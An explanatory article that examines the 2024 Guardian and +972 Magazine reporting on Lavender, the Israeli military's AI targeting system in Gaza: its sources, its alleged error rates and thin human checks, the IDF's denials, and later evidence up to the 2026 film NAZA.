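# The Guardian's 2024 reporting on Israel's Lavender AI targeting system

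## What did the Guardian report about Lavender, and who were its sources?

On 3 April 2024 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI-powered database, Lavender, to identify potential assassination targets in Gaza. According to the reports, Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and in the first weeks of the war the army relied on it with little human checking. The reports drew on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In the +972 article, Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, they say the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision." The military rejects this account and says Lavender only helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

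### The war, targeting and the law

The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then a ground invasion of Gaza, where about 2.3 million people lived. By September 2026, more than seventy thousand people had been killed there, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), intercepts calls, messages and other electronic data, and press accounts credit it with developing Lavender.

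In the procedure that the IDF (2024) sets out for an air strike on a chosen person, an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Lavender is used in the first step. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, observed in Fortune the day after the reports came out that public warnings about AI in war had mostly concerned autonomous weapons. The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott compared the two sides' accounts and concluded that both put a human in the loop, at least technically (Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*). The two sides disagree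 about how much that human did.

The controversy involves two rules of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. The people the IDF counts as lawful targets are members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and anyone who takes a direct part in hostilities. By that definition, a job in Gaza's Hamas-run civil administration does not by itself make someone a target. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians, which militaries call collateral damage, would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The April 2024 reports alleged that the IDF had bombed men whom Lavender had wrongly marked as militants, which raises a problem of distinction, and that it had bombed real militants at home with their families, which raises one of proportionality.

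### The 2021 book and the Gospel

The name Lavender became public in April 2024, but a 2021 English-language book, *The Human-Machine Team*, had already described the idea behind it. The book was published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Its author argued that people cannot find and approve targets fast enough in wartime, a problem he called a "human bottleneck", and proposed a machine that learns from data to solve it. According to Abraham's summary, the machine would rate people by hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. People would choose the first features, and the machine would later find more. The author thought an army could produce tens of thousands of targets this way, while humans would still decide whether to attack.

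Abraham, citing five sources in Unit 8200, identified the writer as the unit's serving commander and noted that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz had reported the same. He did not name the commander. The Guardian named him as Yossi Sariel on 5 April, two days after the Lavender reports, according to Misbar's *Investigative Journalists Not Arab Hackers Exposed the Commander of Israel’s Intelligence Unit* (2024). That September, Sariel announced that he was stepping down over the intelligence failures before 7 October. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024) recalled that the Guardian had called the exposure a "significant security breach".

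The book is good evidence of what one powerful officer wanted, but it does not mention Lavender and cannot show what the army built or how analysts used it in a war that started two years later. The dates also count against the book being a simple blueprint for Lavender. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald fourteen months into the war, found that Sariel wrote the book during a sabbatical in the United States that began in 2019, and that Lavender was developed in 2020, before he took command in February 2021.

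Alongside Lavender, the army had a better-known system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other objects as possible targets, whereas Lavender marks people. The Gospel was central to Abraham's investigation of the bombing of Gaza, which +972 Magazine published on 30 November 2023 under a title that used a source's phrase, "a mass assassination factory". The investigation drew on sources in the Military Intelligence Directorate and the air force, and described how the army was using AI to generate targets far faster than people could.

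The IDF had been fairly open about the Gospel. It acknowledges first using the system in operations in 2021, and describes it as a tool that combines data from separate sources and points analysts towards objects worth investigating. The Post investigation cites a press release of 2 November 2023 in which the IDF credited the Gospel with helping it to bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, had boasted that analysts who once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza got 100 a day with the system. Reporters writing about the Gospel could therefore compare their sources' accounts with the army's own publicity. They had far less such material on Lavender, so they relied more on the officers' testimony.

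### How the reporters worked

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist and filmmaker based in Jerusalem, obtained the testimony for +972 and Local Call. Bethan McKernan, the Guardian's Jerusalem correspondent, and Harry Davies, an investigative journalist at the paper, wrote the Guardian's article. Other outlets immediately disagreed about whether the Guardian had done its own interviews. Meyer wrote that +972 had shared the accounts with the Guardian. SiliconANGLE reported in *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024), posted on the evening of publication, that the Guardian had confirmed the story "after also speaking to the sources".

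Meyer's version is very probably the right one. GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender* also reports that the six spoke to a reporter for +972, and Abraham's own article presents them as people who talked to +972 and Local Call. SiliconANGLE was also careless elsewhere in the same piece, where it reported that the 37,000 people Lavender had marked had been killed. A Guardian reporter could still have called one of the officers, but the two articles are best read as presenting testimony from the same witnesses. The Guardian's decision to publish adds some support, because it means a second newsroom judged the material fit to print.

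In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast about his work on the war in general, Abraham later explained how he finds such people. Few come to him, so he asks each contact for another until he reaches someone with direct knowledge. He may talk to that person for up to six hours, and most of what they say is never published. If he has only testimony for a claim, he wants at least three sources and often has four or five.

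Israeli law also requires any article that reveals new information on security matters to go to the military censor before publication. Abraham describes an officer going through the text paragraph by paragraph over the telephone and ordering deletions. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, the censor blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700 others, and both figures more than doubled in 2024. The law forbids the outlets to disclose whether or where the censor cut anything, so readers cannot tell whether a gap in the Lavender article reflects something the officers did not know, something Abraham left out, or something the censor removed. The censor's clearance also does not confirm that the article is accurate.

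### The six officers

According to Abraham, all six officers served in the army during the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. He identifies five of them by letter. A. was an officer in a target operation room. The army drafted B., whom Abraham calls a senior officer, into such a room immediately after 7 October, and he used Lavender. C. worked with various automated programs. The army also called up D. immediately after the attack, and Abraham describes E. only as an intelligence source. He attributes many other quotations to "one source" or "another source". One of these sources worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, and he may be the sixth officer or one of the five identified by letter.

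This makes it hard to say how many people stand behind a given statement, and "six officers" can suggest more agreement than the article claims. Abraham sometimes gives a count. He cites four sources for the figure of 37,000, three for the use of unguided bombs against junior militants, and two for the number of civilians whom a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill, though those two gave different limits. Much of the most specific testimony about working with Lavender, including how few seconds an officer spent on each marked person, comes from B. alone. He was well placed to know what he himself did, but his account is weaker evidence of how officers in other rooms worked.

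Because the sources are anonymous, readers lack most of the information they would want in order to judge these accounts, including exact rank, unit, dates of service and, for several sources, the stage of targeting at which they worked. The stage matters because someone in a target room sees approvals go through but may never see the data behind a marking, while a data scientist sees the data but may never see the approvals. The sources also differ on timing. E. said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than about two weeks at the start of the war. Another source recalled that the army put everyone Lavender had marked into its tracking systems some weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. Perhaps one of them was wrong, but they may equally have served in different places or been describing different steps of the process.

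The officers had a clear reason to stay unnamed, because it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. The Post explained this when an intelligence officer asked it for anonymity. Abraham also kept his sources anonymous in *NAZA*, the 2026 documentary he made with Rachel Szor, which hides its speakers' faces and alters their voices.

More is known about the sources' motives. On the American news programme Democracy Now!, two days after publication, Abraham described his sources as people "shocked by committing atrocities". GIJN reported that a year later, at a journalism festival in Perugia, he divided them into whistleblowers who think they took part in crimes and people who see nothing wrong in what they did and are happy to talk to a curious Israeli. The article fits the second description better. One source defended the reliance on Lavender, saying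 a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He said he was speaking partly because he feared the killing would make Israelis less safe in the long run. Sources who describe a lack of checking and then justify it seem unlikely to be exaggerating to damage the army, though they could have exaggerated for other reasons, such as pride in the machine.

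Outsiders could not test any of this in April 2024. Meyer wrote in Fortune that the magazine could not verify the accounts. Cox, a former military lawyer commenting under Elliott's essay, urged "extreme caution" with reporting that rests on unnamed sources, whose views might or might not be unbiased and drawn from long personal knowledge. The IDF makes the same objection to "unidentified sources". The objection is fair to a point, but the article did not rest on the officers alone.

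Abraham had also obtained footage and slides of a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as "Col. Yoav". The colonel described a system that learns the features of known Hamas operatives and then ranks other Palestinians by their similarity to them. He said the army had used it to find commanders of missile squads in the fighting of May 2021, and that humans make the final decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that the IDF had a system of this general kind, since it comes from the man in charge and predates the war. It doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results after 7 October, for which the only evidence was the officers' testimony.

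### Two versions of the same testimony

The +972 article, "The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza", describes a whole policy of killing and presents Lavender as the part that made it possible on such a scale. It follows a strike through six stages: Lavender, the tracking of marked people to their family homes, the choice of bomb, the number of civilians the army was prepared to kill, the faulty estimates of how many were in the house, and strikes on homes when the target was absent. Abraham also quotes Palestinians who lived through some of the bombings, including a man who lost eleven relatives in Shuja'iya, east of Gaza City.

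Judging by the summary in the Israeli outlet Ynetnews, the Guardian's version focused more on the officers' experience of the technology. It led with the number of potential targets and the killing of civilians that the army had authorised, then presented the testimony as a rare first-hand view of a system that had changed the relationship between soldiers and machines. The Guardian also called Lavender an AI-powered database, while Abraham prefers "machine". The Guardian's term is closer to the IDF's, which leaves out the AI. The Ynetnews summary is imperfect, however. It says the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every five targets, while Abraham's sources said for each one, and it attributes part of the IDF's statement to the Guardian. Its omission of the home-tracking system is therefore weak evidence that the Guardian played that system down.

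Ynetnews also presented the investigation as the Guardian's and did not mention +972 or Local Call. Abraham says Israeli media often ignore a story in his own outlets but then report that the Guardian has published it. He recalled that the Lavender story caused shock abroad, while much of the Israeli coverage treated it as praise for the army's technology.

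## How was Lavender used, according to the officers?

The officers told Abraham that in Israel's earlier wars, a "human target" meant a senior commander, whom the army's lawyers allowed it to kill at home even with civilians around him. Before the army bombed such a man, an officer had to gather evidence of his rank, get his address and phone number, and find out when he was home. Analysts could do this by hand because the list held a few dozen names. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of men, and B. said Israeli intelligence did not know who the junior members were because it had never routinely tracked them.

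### From surveillance data to a rating

According to the officers, Lavender was meant to find militants by analysing surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Like the system in Col. Yoav's lecture, it learned the features of known militants from training data and then looked for those features in everyone else.

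Outside writers disagree about what kind of machine learning this was. An article from the Lieber Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, describes supervised learning, in which developers train a system on labelled examples. Elliott uses the same term for something closer to a set of rules: a person specifies the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds people who fit. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2024), in an analysis of four Israeli digital tools, describes "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers label some known militants and leave everyone else, including other militants, unlabelled.

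Human Rights Watch's account of the training data has the best source, Col. Yoav's lecture, though the group acknowledges that he may have been describing a different tool built on the same technology. If this account is right, the data included no confirmed civilians, so developers could not use it to count the system's mistakes. They would have had to check samples of its output by hand, which the officers say intelligence staff did.

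The source who had worked with Lavender's data science team objected that the team applied the label "Hamas operative" loosely. He said it trained the system on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and about civil defence workers, who do rescue work. A system trained on rescue workers' phone habits will also give high ratings to other people who communicate like them, most of whom are civilians.

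The officers said Lavender also wrongly marked police officers, relatives of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Better training would not have prevented all of these errors, because even an excellent model will rate the wrong man if the phone records attached to him belong to someone else.

### The threshold and the 37,000

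To turn ratings into a list, the army had to choose a threshold, the score above which a person counted as a militant. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and he recalled constant pressure, with shouting, to bring more targets. The number of people marked was 37,000 "at its peak", in his words, and it changed as the army moved the threshold. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many militants there were in Gaza, and it is not a count of the people the army attacked.

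B. also said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the system then flagged civil defence staff and police. A broader definition and a lower threshold produce different errors, though B. spoke of them as if they were the same thing. A lower threshold adds people who less closely resemble known militants, while a broader definition changes who counts as an operative, so a police officer can get a high rating and be treated as a correct result.

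At first the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was correct in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved its sweeping use. After that, the officers said, they had to treat a marking much like an order and were not required to ask why the system had made it or to look at the raw intelligence.

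The reported error rate of 10 percent comes from this sample. Ten percent of 37,000 is roughly 3,700 people wrongly marked, but if the sample held 300 people, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. A bigger problem is that the sample tested the list at only one threshold, and the army kept changing the threshold. Abraham also describes the test in two ways, once as a check of "affiliation with Hamas" and once as a check of membership in its military wing. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, more than 10 percent of the people on the list were outside the military wing. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of people killed by mistake. The sample also contained only people whom Lavender had marked, so it can't be used to estimate how many militants the system missed.

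A list like this is hard to get right when civilians far outnumber militants, because even a low error rate among civilians can put many of them on the list. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000,000 adults include 30,000 militants, so civilians outnumber militants about 32 to one. If a system marks 90 percent of the militants and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else, its list will contain 27,000 militants and 9,700 civilians. About 26 percent of the 36,700 people on the list will be false positives, meaning people marked as militants who are not.

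The next table keeps the same invented population and moves the threshold. All the percentages are made up.

| Threshold | Militants marked | Others wrongly marked | Length of list | False positives on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21,000 (70%) | 1,940 (0.2%) | 22,940 | 8% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 36,700 | 26% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 29,100 (3%) | 57,600 | 51% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 20,900 people to the list, of whom only 1,500 are militants. The real share of militants could be much higher, but the people added would still be less likely to be militants than those already on the list, as long as a higher score really does mean a higher chance of being a militant. So if the army measured 90 percent accuracy and then lowered the threshold to find more targets on a slow day, probably more than one in ten of the people it added were not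 militants.

In the same example, if only 10 percent of the list were false positives, a system that caught 27,000 militants could wrongly mark at most 3,000 of the 970,000 others, or about 0.3 percent. Lavender may have been that accurate, given how closely Israel watches Gaza. The checkers may also have been generous about what they counted as correct, and the testimony doesn't settle which explanation is right.

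### Twenty seconds

The officers said that before the army bombed the home of a supposed junior militant, the only check on Lavender's choice was whether the person was male. The army assumed that the armed groups' military wings had no women, so it treated any woman on the list as a mistake. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, did dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers made fuller checks at first, he said, but dropped them once the system seemed to be right most of the time. The IDF, by contrast, says that an analyst independently examines every target.

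This check would catch a phone a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or less than three days for ten officers on eight-hour shifts. No source says that officers went through the whole list at this pace. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, which a hundred officers could finish in eight days. Ten minutes is far less than the old procedure took, but it would have left time to look at some of the intelligence behind a marking. The length of the list therefore doesn't fully explain why the check was so short. The officers also attributed the short checks to the army's decision to accept errors. One who used Lavender said that "mistakes were treated statistically", meaning that an officer who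 was unsure about a person went ahead because the system was right often enough overall.

It is unclear how long this went on. Abraham later said on the +972 Magazine podcast that, apart from the limits on civilian deaths, checking the target's sex was the only supervision of Lavender's choices for "many, many months". But E. remembered the mass bombing of junior militants ending after a week or two, about when the army gave its sweeping approval. If E. had the dates right, few of those bombings can have happened under that approval. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home. They attributed this partly to American pressure, and noted that by then most homes were damaged or destroyed and most people displaced.

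### Where's Daddy? and the family home

The army then had to find the people it had approved for attack. The officers described several automated programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", that tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, though it could not confirm other technical details.

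In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers entered several thousand people into these programs, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later, according to one source, they entered everyone Lavender had marked, including some minors. Another source said he had once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later came to see this as a serious decision, and said that nobody senior made such decisions.

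The officers said the army bombed homes because the surveillance system could link almost every resident to a house, so a man was easiest to find when he returned there. A. said that the army bombed homes "as a first option" and that the system was built to look for people there. On the podcast, Abraham relayed another source's explanation that Gaza offered a few hundred targets such as rocket launchers, ammunition stores and tunnels, whereas 40,000 suspected militants had 40,000 houses.

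The officers accepted part of the army's defence. They said that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and that its fighters travel in ambulances, and they blamed many civilian deaths on this. But several insisted that this defence did not apply to the homes, because no military activity was taking place in them. A. gave the example of one militant in a house with ten other people, usually women and children, who would make up most of the dead.

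Abraham supports this with United Nations figures, according to which 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. That is what one would expect if the army was bombing homes with whole families inside. The figures cannot show who the target of each strike was, or whether Lavender had marked him.

Human Rights Watch argues that phone location data is too imprecise to place a particular person in a particular building, and that people in a war often change phones. An error at the first stage could also carry over to the tracking stage. If a militant had given his phone to his brother, accurate tracking could still lead the air force to the brother's family.

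### The bomb and the permitted deaths

Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs to kill junior militants marked by Lavender. C. said that precision weapons were expensive and in short supply, and the army did not want to waste them on unimportant people. The army therefore left a junior militant alone if he was in a high-rise, where killing him would have taken an expensive bomb that can destroy a single floor. If he was in a building of only a few floors, an unguided bomb could collapse the building on everyone inside.

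Whether the army could bomb a house depended on how many civilians it expected to kill. For a junior militant, one source put the limit in the first weeks at 20 and another at 15, whatever the man's age or importance. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. The IDF denies that it fixed such numbers in advance. B. complained that the limit of five made attacks very difficult, because the army couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home. This suggests the limits did stop some strikes, though he also said officers hardly counted the people in a house in the first week.

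The limits for commanders were much higher. B. said the army knew it would kill more than 100 civilians when it bombed Shuja'iya on 2 December 2023, in a strike aimed at the Hamas battalion commander Wisam Farhat. Another source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in the Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October. For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Gersten recalled that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

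All these numbers are upper limits, and the actual toll could be lower. A resident of Al-Bureij remembered people pulling out about 50 bodies on the first day after the Nofal strike, and the digging went on for five days. On the +972 Magazine podcast, Abraham said he had challenged his sources to work out the toll of bombing 40,000 houses with up to 20 civilian deaths in each, and that they often accepted the answer as the consequence of the policy. That calculation gives 800,000 deaths, more than ten times the number of people killed in Gaza by September 2026, so it can't be used to estimate the actual toll. The limit is better read as the number of civilian deaths an officer could approve without asking anyone more senior.

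### The strike

To apply a limit, the army needed to know how many people were in the house. According to Abraham, officers used to find out by watching the building before a strike. In this war, his sources said, software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten people was counted as having five, though the results were not always whole numbers.

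This method can dangerously undercount the people in a house, because those who flee one house often crowd into another. If the ten residents had stayed and taken in a second family of ten, the software would still have counted five people, within even the strictest limit B. mentioned, when twenty were inside. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The population figures may also have been out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the army's evacuation website that appeared to be used partly to project civilian harm. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census, but the group could not confirm how the army used them.

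Hours could also pass between the alert and the bombing. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved his family to another house. Two other families with children were inside. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home where the target turned out to be absent.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. After the air force told an officer whether the building had collapsed, the officer moved on to the next target. The army therefore had no routine way to tell whether these strikes were killing the people on its list, or whether the 90 percent accuracy rate from its early sample still held.

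## What does the Israeli military deny, and what has later evidence shown?

The IDF disputes most of what the officers said. It sent the Guardian a statement in April 2024 and published an explainer on Lavender and the Gospel that June. It last updated the explainer on 19 October 2026. In September and October 2026 it also responded to *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor's documentary.

The IDF says its analysts have to work through huge amounts of intelligence because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters who hide among civilians. It describes Lavender as a tool that organises and cross-references material analysts have already gathered and assessed. Under a standing Intelligence Directorate procedure, it says, an analyst must then establish that a person is a lawful target before a second officer and a commander consider the case. The IDF also says its tools make analysts less likely to make mistakes.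 In April 2024 it rejected outright any suggestion of a policy "to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

Most of these statements are about what the IDF's directives require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Soldiers sometimes break rules, and superiors sometimes tell them to, so both accounts can often be true. Neither the statement nor the explainer includes figures on what analysts did in practice, such as how long they spent on each person or how many proposed targets they rejected.

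### Does Lavender predict who is a militant?

The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This contradicts the officers, who said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant.

Col. Yoav of the IDF had described such a system in his lecture at Tel Aviv University, which the Israeli press covered at the time. In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he calls one of his unit's most significant tools "a system that knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. According to The Jerusalem Post, he also said the unit's new methods helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting of May 2021.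 Israel Defense reported that the unit updated the system about 150 times during that fighting. According to Human Rights Watch, he described the system's purpose as "finding new terrorists".

The IDF's April 2024 denial is very probably false as worded. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the colonel may have been talking about a tool other than Lavender, but the IDF denied using any system of this kind, whatever its name. The IDF could have stopped using the tool after the lecture, though it has not said so. It could also mean that a ranking only helps an analyst to decide and so does not "identify" anyone. But a score for how closely a person resembles known militants is a prediction in the ordinary sense, even if an analyst makes the final decision.

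The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation supports the same conclusion. Three people familiar with the systems told the newspaper that Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to The Jerusalem Post. They said a person's score could rise if his name appeared in Hamas files, or for some of the reasons Sariel listed in his 2021 book, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Perhaps the army built what he had proposed, though some of the sources may have been repeating his well-known book.

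The IDF's June 2024 explainer denies that Lavender and the Gospel "autonomously select strike targets". This is narrower than its earlier denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist, which the explainer does not repeat, even as updated in October 2026. The IDF made a similar denial on 1 October 2026, saying that AI had "never independently selected targets" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). The officers described a person approving each marked man, however briefly, so this denial and their testimony can both be true. However, the +972 headline about an AI machine "directing" a bombing spree did invite such a denial.

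### From the database to a target

The IDF has never disputed that Lavender exists or that analysts use it. Four days after the reports came out, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about suspected Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). The IDF objects that Lavender is "simply a database" and that the people in it are not confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

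The IDF's description of Lavender as a database does little to settle whether it scores people, because a database can store a score for each person. The IDF also warns in the explainer that analysts may not identify someone as a terrorist solely because he is in the database. The database must therefore include people whose status is undecided, and the IDF does not explain how they were added.

Lavender may well never have been a formal list of approved targets, but the officers said that the army came to treat a marking much like an order. The New York Times later found other evidence of this. For an investigation published on 26 December 2024, its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News. Three officers told them that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant if he was "simply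 listed on Lavender".

The IDF (2025) replied a month later that it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It added that the witnesses might not have known about later checks, and that they were only three of more than a hundred interviewees. But only about 25 of those interviewees had worked on selecting targets, so the three were roughly one in eight, and some of the 25 may never have used Lavender. The IDF's stronger point was that the Times had not presented the practice as a general trend. The Times's finding suggests that the checks varied between units, which would also explain how B. could spend 20 seconds on each person while analysts elsewhere did the work properly.

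The IDF's claim that analysts must independently verify each target can therefore accurately describe the rules, even if B. didn't follow them. However, the officers also said that the army had approved the sweeping use of Lavender after checking a sample of its output. If someone with the authority to change the procedure gave that approval, the officers who skipped the checks were following orders. The IDF says its regulations allow no such exception, so the two accounts conflict on this point.

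The Post's sources also gave reasons to doubt that later reviewers would catch an analyst's mistakes. Ynet's *Man replaced by machine* reports that before the war, Unit 8200 required at least two independent sources for a target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Former senior officials told the Post that intelligence reports often did not show commanders whether information came from people or from AI. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. A commander who does not know that information came from an algorithm has less reason to question it. The IDF replied to the Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

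### Permitted civilian deaths

The IDF told the Guardian that it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike, not "categorically". In October 2026 it said its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior militant. The officers had reported limits of 15 or 20.

The Times reported a similar number. In the hours after the 7 October attack, the army changed its rules to permit strikes that would harm up to 20 civilians when the targets were relatively low-level militants, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Airwars, a conflict monitor in London, supplied data for the Times investigation and had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but was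 still acting lawfully, The Forward reported.

The IDF told the Times that its regulations can require approval from a more senior commander when the expected civilian harm exceeds certain thresholds. It said commanders must still assess each strike individually when the expected harm is below a threshold. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official made the same argument about *NAZA* in September 2026 and said that an interviewee had probably mistaken an authorisation threshold for permission to kill that many people.

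The official may be right about the confusion, in which case the accounts differ less than they seem to. Suppose a commander could approve a strike expected to kill 20 civilians without asking a superior. The IDF can call 20 an approval threshold, while an officer under pressure to produce targets sees it as the number he is allowed to kill. Whether it worked as blanket permission depends on how seriously the commander weighed each case in practice. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, an article sympathetic to the army, also says the IDF sets a "formula" for acceptable civilian deaths, but says this never leads to automatic approval.

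The IDF's and the officers' accounts of the largest strikes are harder to reconcile. The IDF said in January 2025 that it had never authorised an attack solely to kill one Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. The officers said it had knowingly done so in the strike on Farhat and had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Nofal. But the IDF added that it had attacked senior figures who were operating with other militants from important military sites. If it counts the strikes on Farhat and Nofal among those attacks, its denial doesn't cover them; otherwise, either the IDF or the officers are wrong.

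The IDF has conceded a good deal on other parts of the testimony. When asked about using a neighbourhood's evacuation rate to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, it called the criticism "partial and flawed" but did not deny the practice. It said it also used visual surveillance and careful timing where feasible. It agreed that the Times's finding that officers often lacked the time or resources for such measures was true of certain phases of the war. That fits the officers' account of crude estimates in the first weeks.

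The IDF also acknowledges using unguided bombs, though it says most of its munitions are precision-guided and aircraft systems help pilots drop unguided ones accurately. Neither point contradicts the three sources who said the army used unguided bombs on junior militants, and accuracy does little to protect the other people in a house that a bomb is meant to collapse.

### The 2025 militant database

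In 2025 Abraham and Emma Graham-Harrison of the Guardian reported on a classified database that Israeli military intelligence kept of militants in Gaza. It contained 47,653 names, according to the +972 article, which the French academic group AURDIP reposted as *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. In May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. The official death toll in Gaza was then 52,928, according to Common Dreams. The militants listed as dead were about 17 percent of that toll, so the reporters concluded that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians.

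That calculation counts everyone else who died as a civilian. The true civilian share would be lower if the army had killed many militants whose names it did not have or whose deaths it had not recorded. It could be higher if the official toll left out many civilians.

The database is limited evidence about Lavender. Sources told the reporters that the army had compiled it from internal Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents, though the reporters could not verify this. If so, the names did not come from software that assessed people's behaviour. The database also lists more people than the 37,000 Lavender marked at its peak. By the army's count, then, there were enough militants in Gaza for all 37,000 markings to be correct, but this does not show that Lavender marked the right people.

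The army could compare the names on the two lists to count the people Lavender marked who do not appear in the armed groups' documents. That would be a much better test than the early sample of several hundred people, although the documents may be incomplete too. Outsiders cannot make the comparison. They also cannot use the deaths in the database to measure the harm Lavender caused, because the army killed people in many other ways, including in ground fighting.

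### NAZA and the seven stages

*NAZA*, a film produced by the Guardian, premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. In it, 24 unnamed insiders describe how the army chose and bombed its targets. According to Mottram's *NAZA review* (2026), Abraham and Szor filmed the interviews on rooftops at night.

The film's interviewees describe an AI-assisted system that identified targets using data from thousands of hacked mobile phones, according to Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026). They say a child's phone picking up the phrase "daddy's home" could be enough to trigger an airstrike. This goes further than the 2024 testimony about Where's Daddy?, in which an officer received an automated alert that a marked man had come home. Abraham told Reuters that the film shows a system designed to target people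 in their family homes, sometimes with 500 civilians expected to die.

The IDF calls the figure of 500 completely false and says that it never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill anything like that number. It also denies that AI generated tens of thousands of human targets that the army then struck. Its main objection is that the interviewees saw too little of the process. The military official who spoke to i24NEWS divided it into seven stages:

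1. Analysts gather and cross-reference intelligence.
2. A different intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target.
3. Operational staff choose the munition, the timing and the intended effect.
4. Military lawyers review the plan.
5. A commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage and approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff check new surveillance or intelligence, which can lead them to change or cancel the strike.
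7. A separate unit assesses the outcome.

The official said that all the interviewees worked at the first stage and had no access to the later ones. An analyst might therefore remember a high early estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, even though planners had since changed the weapon or the timing, or received new evacuation data. This is a reasonable explanation of how an honest witness could be wrong about the 500, and it could also apply to some of the 2024 testimony about bombs and civilian deaths.

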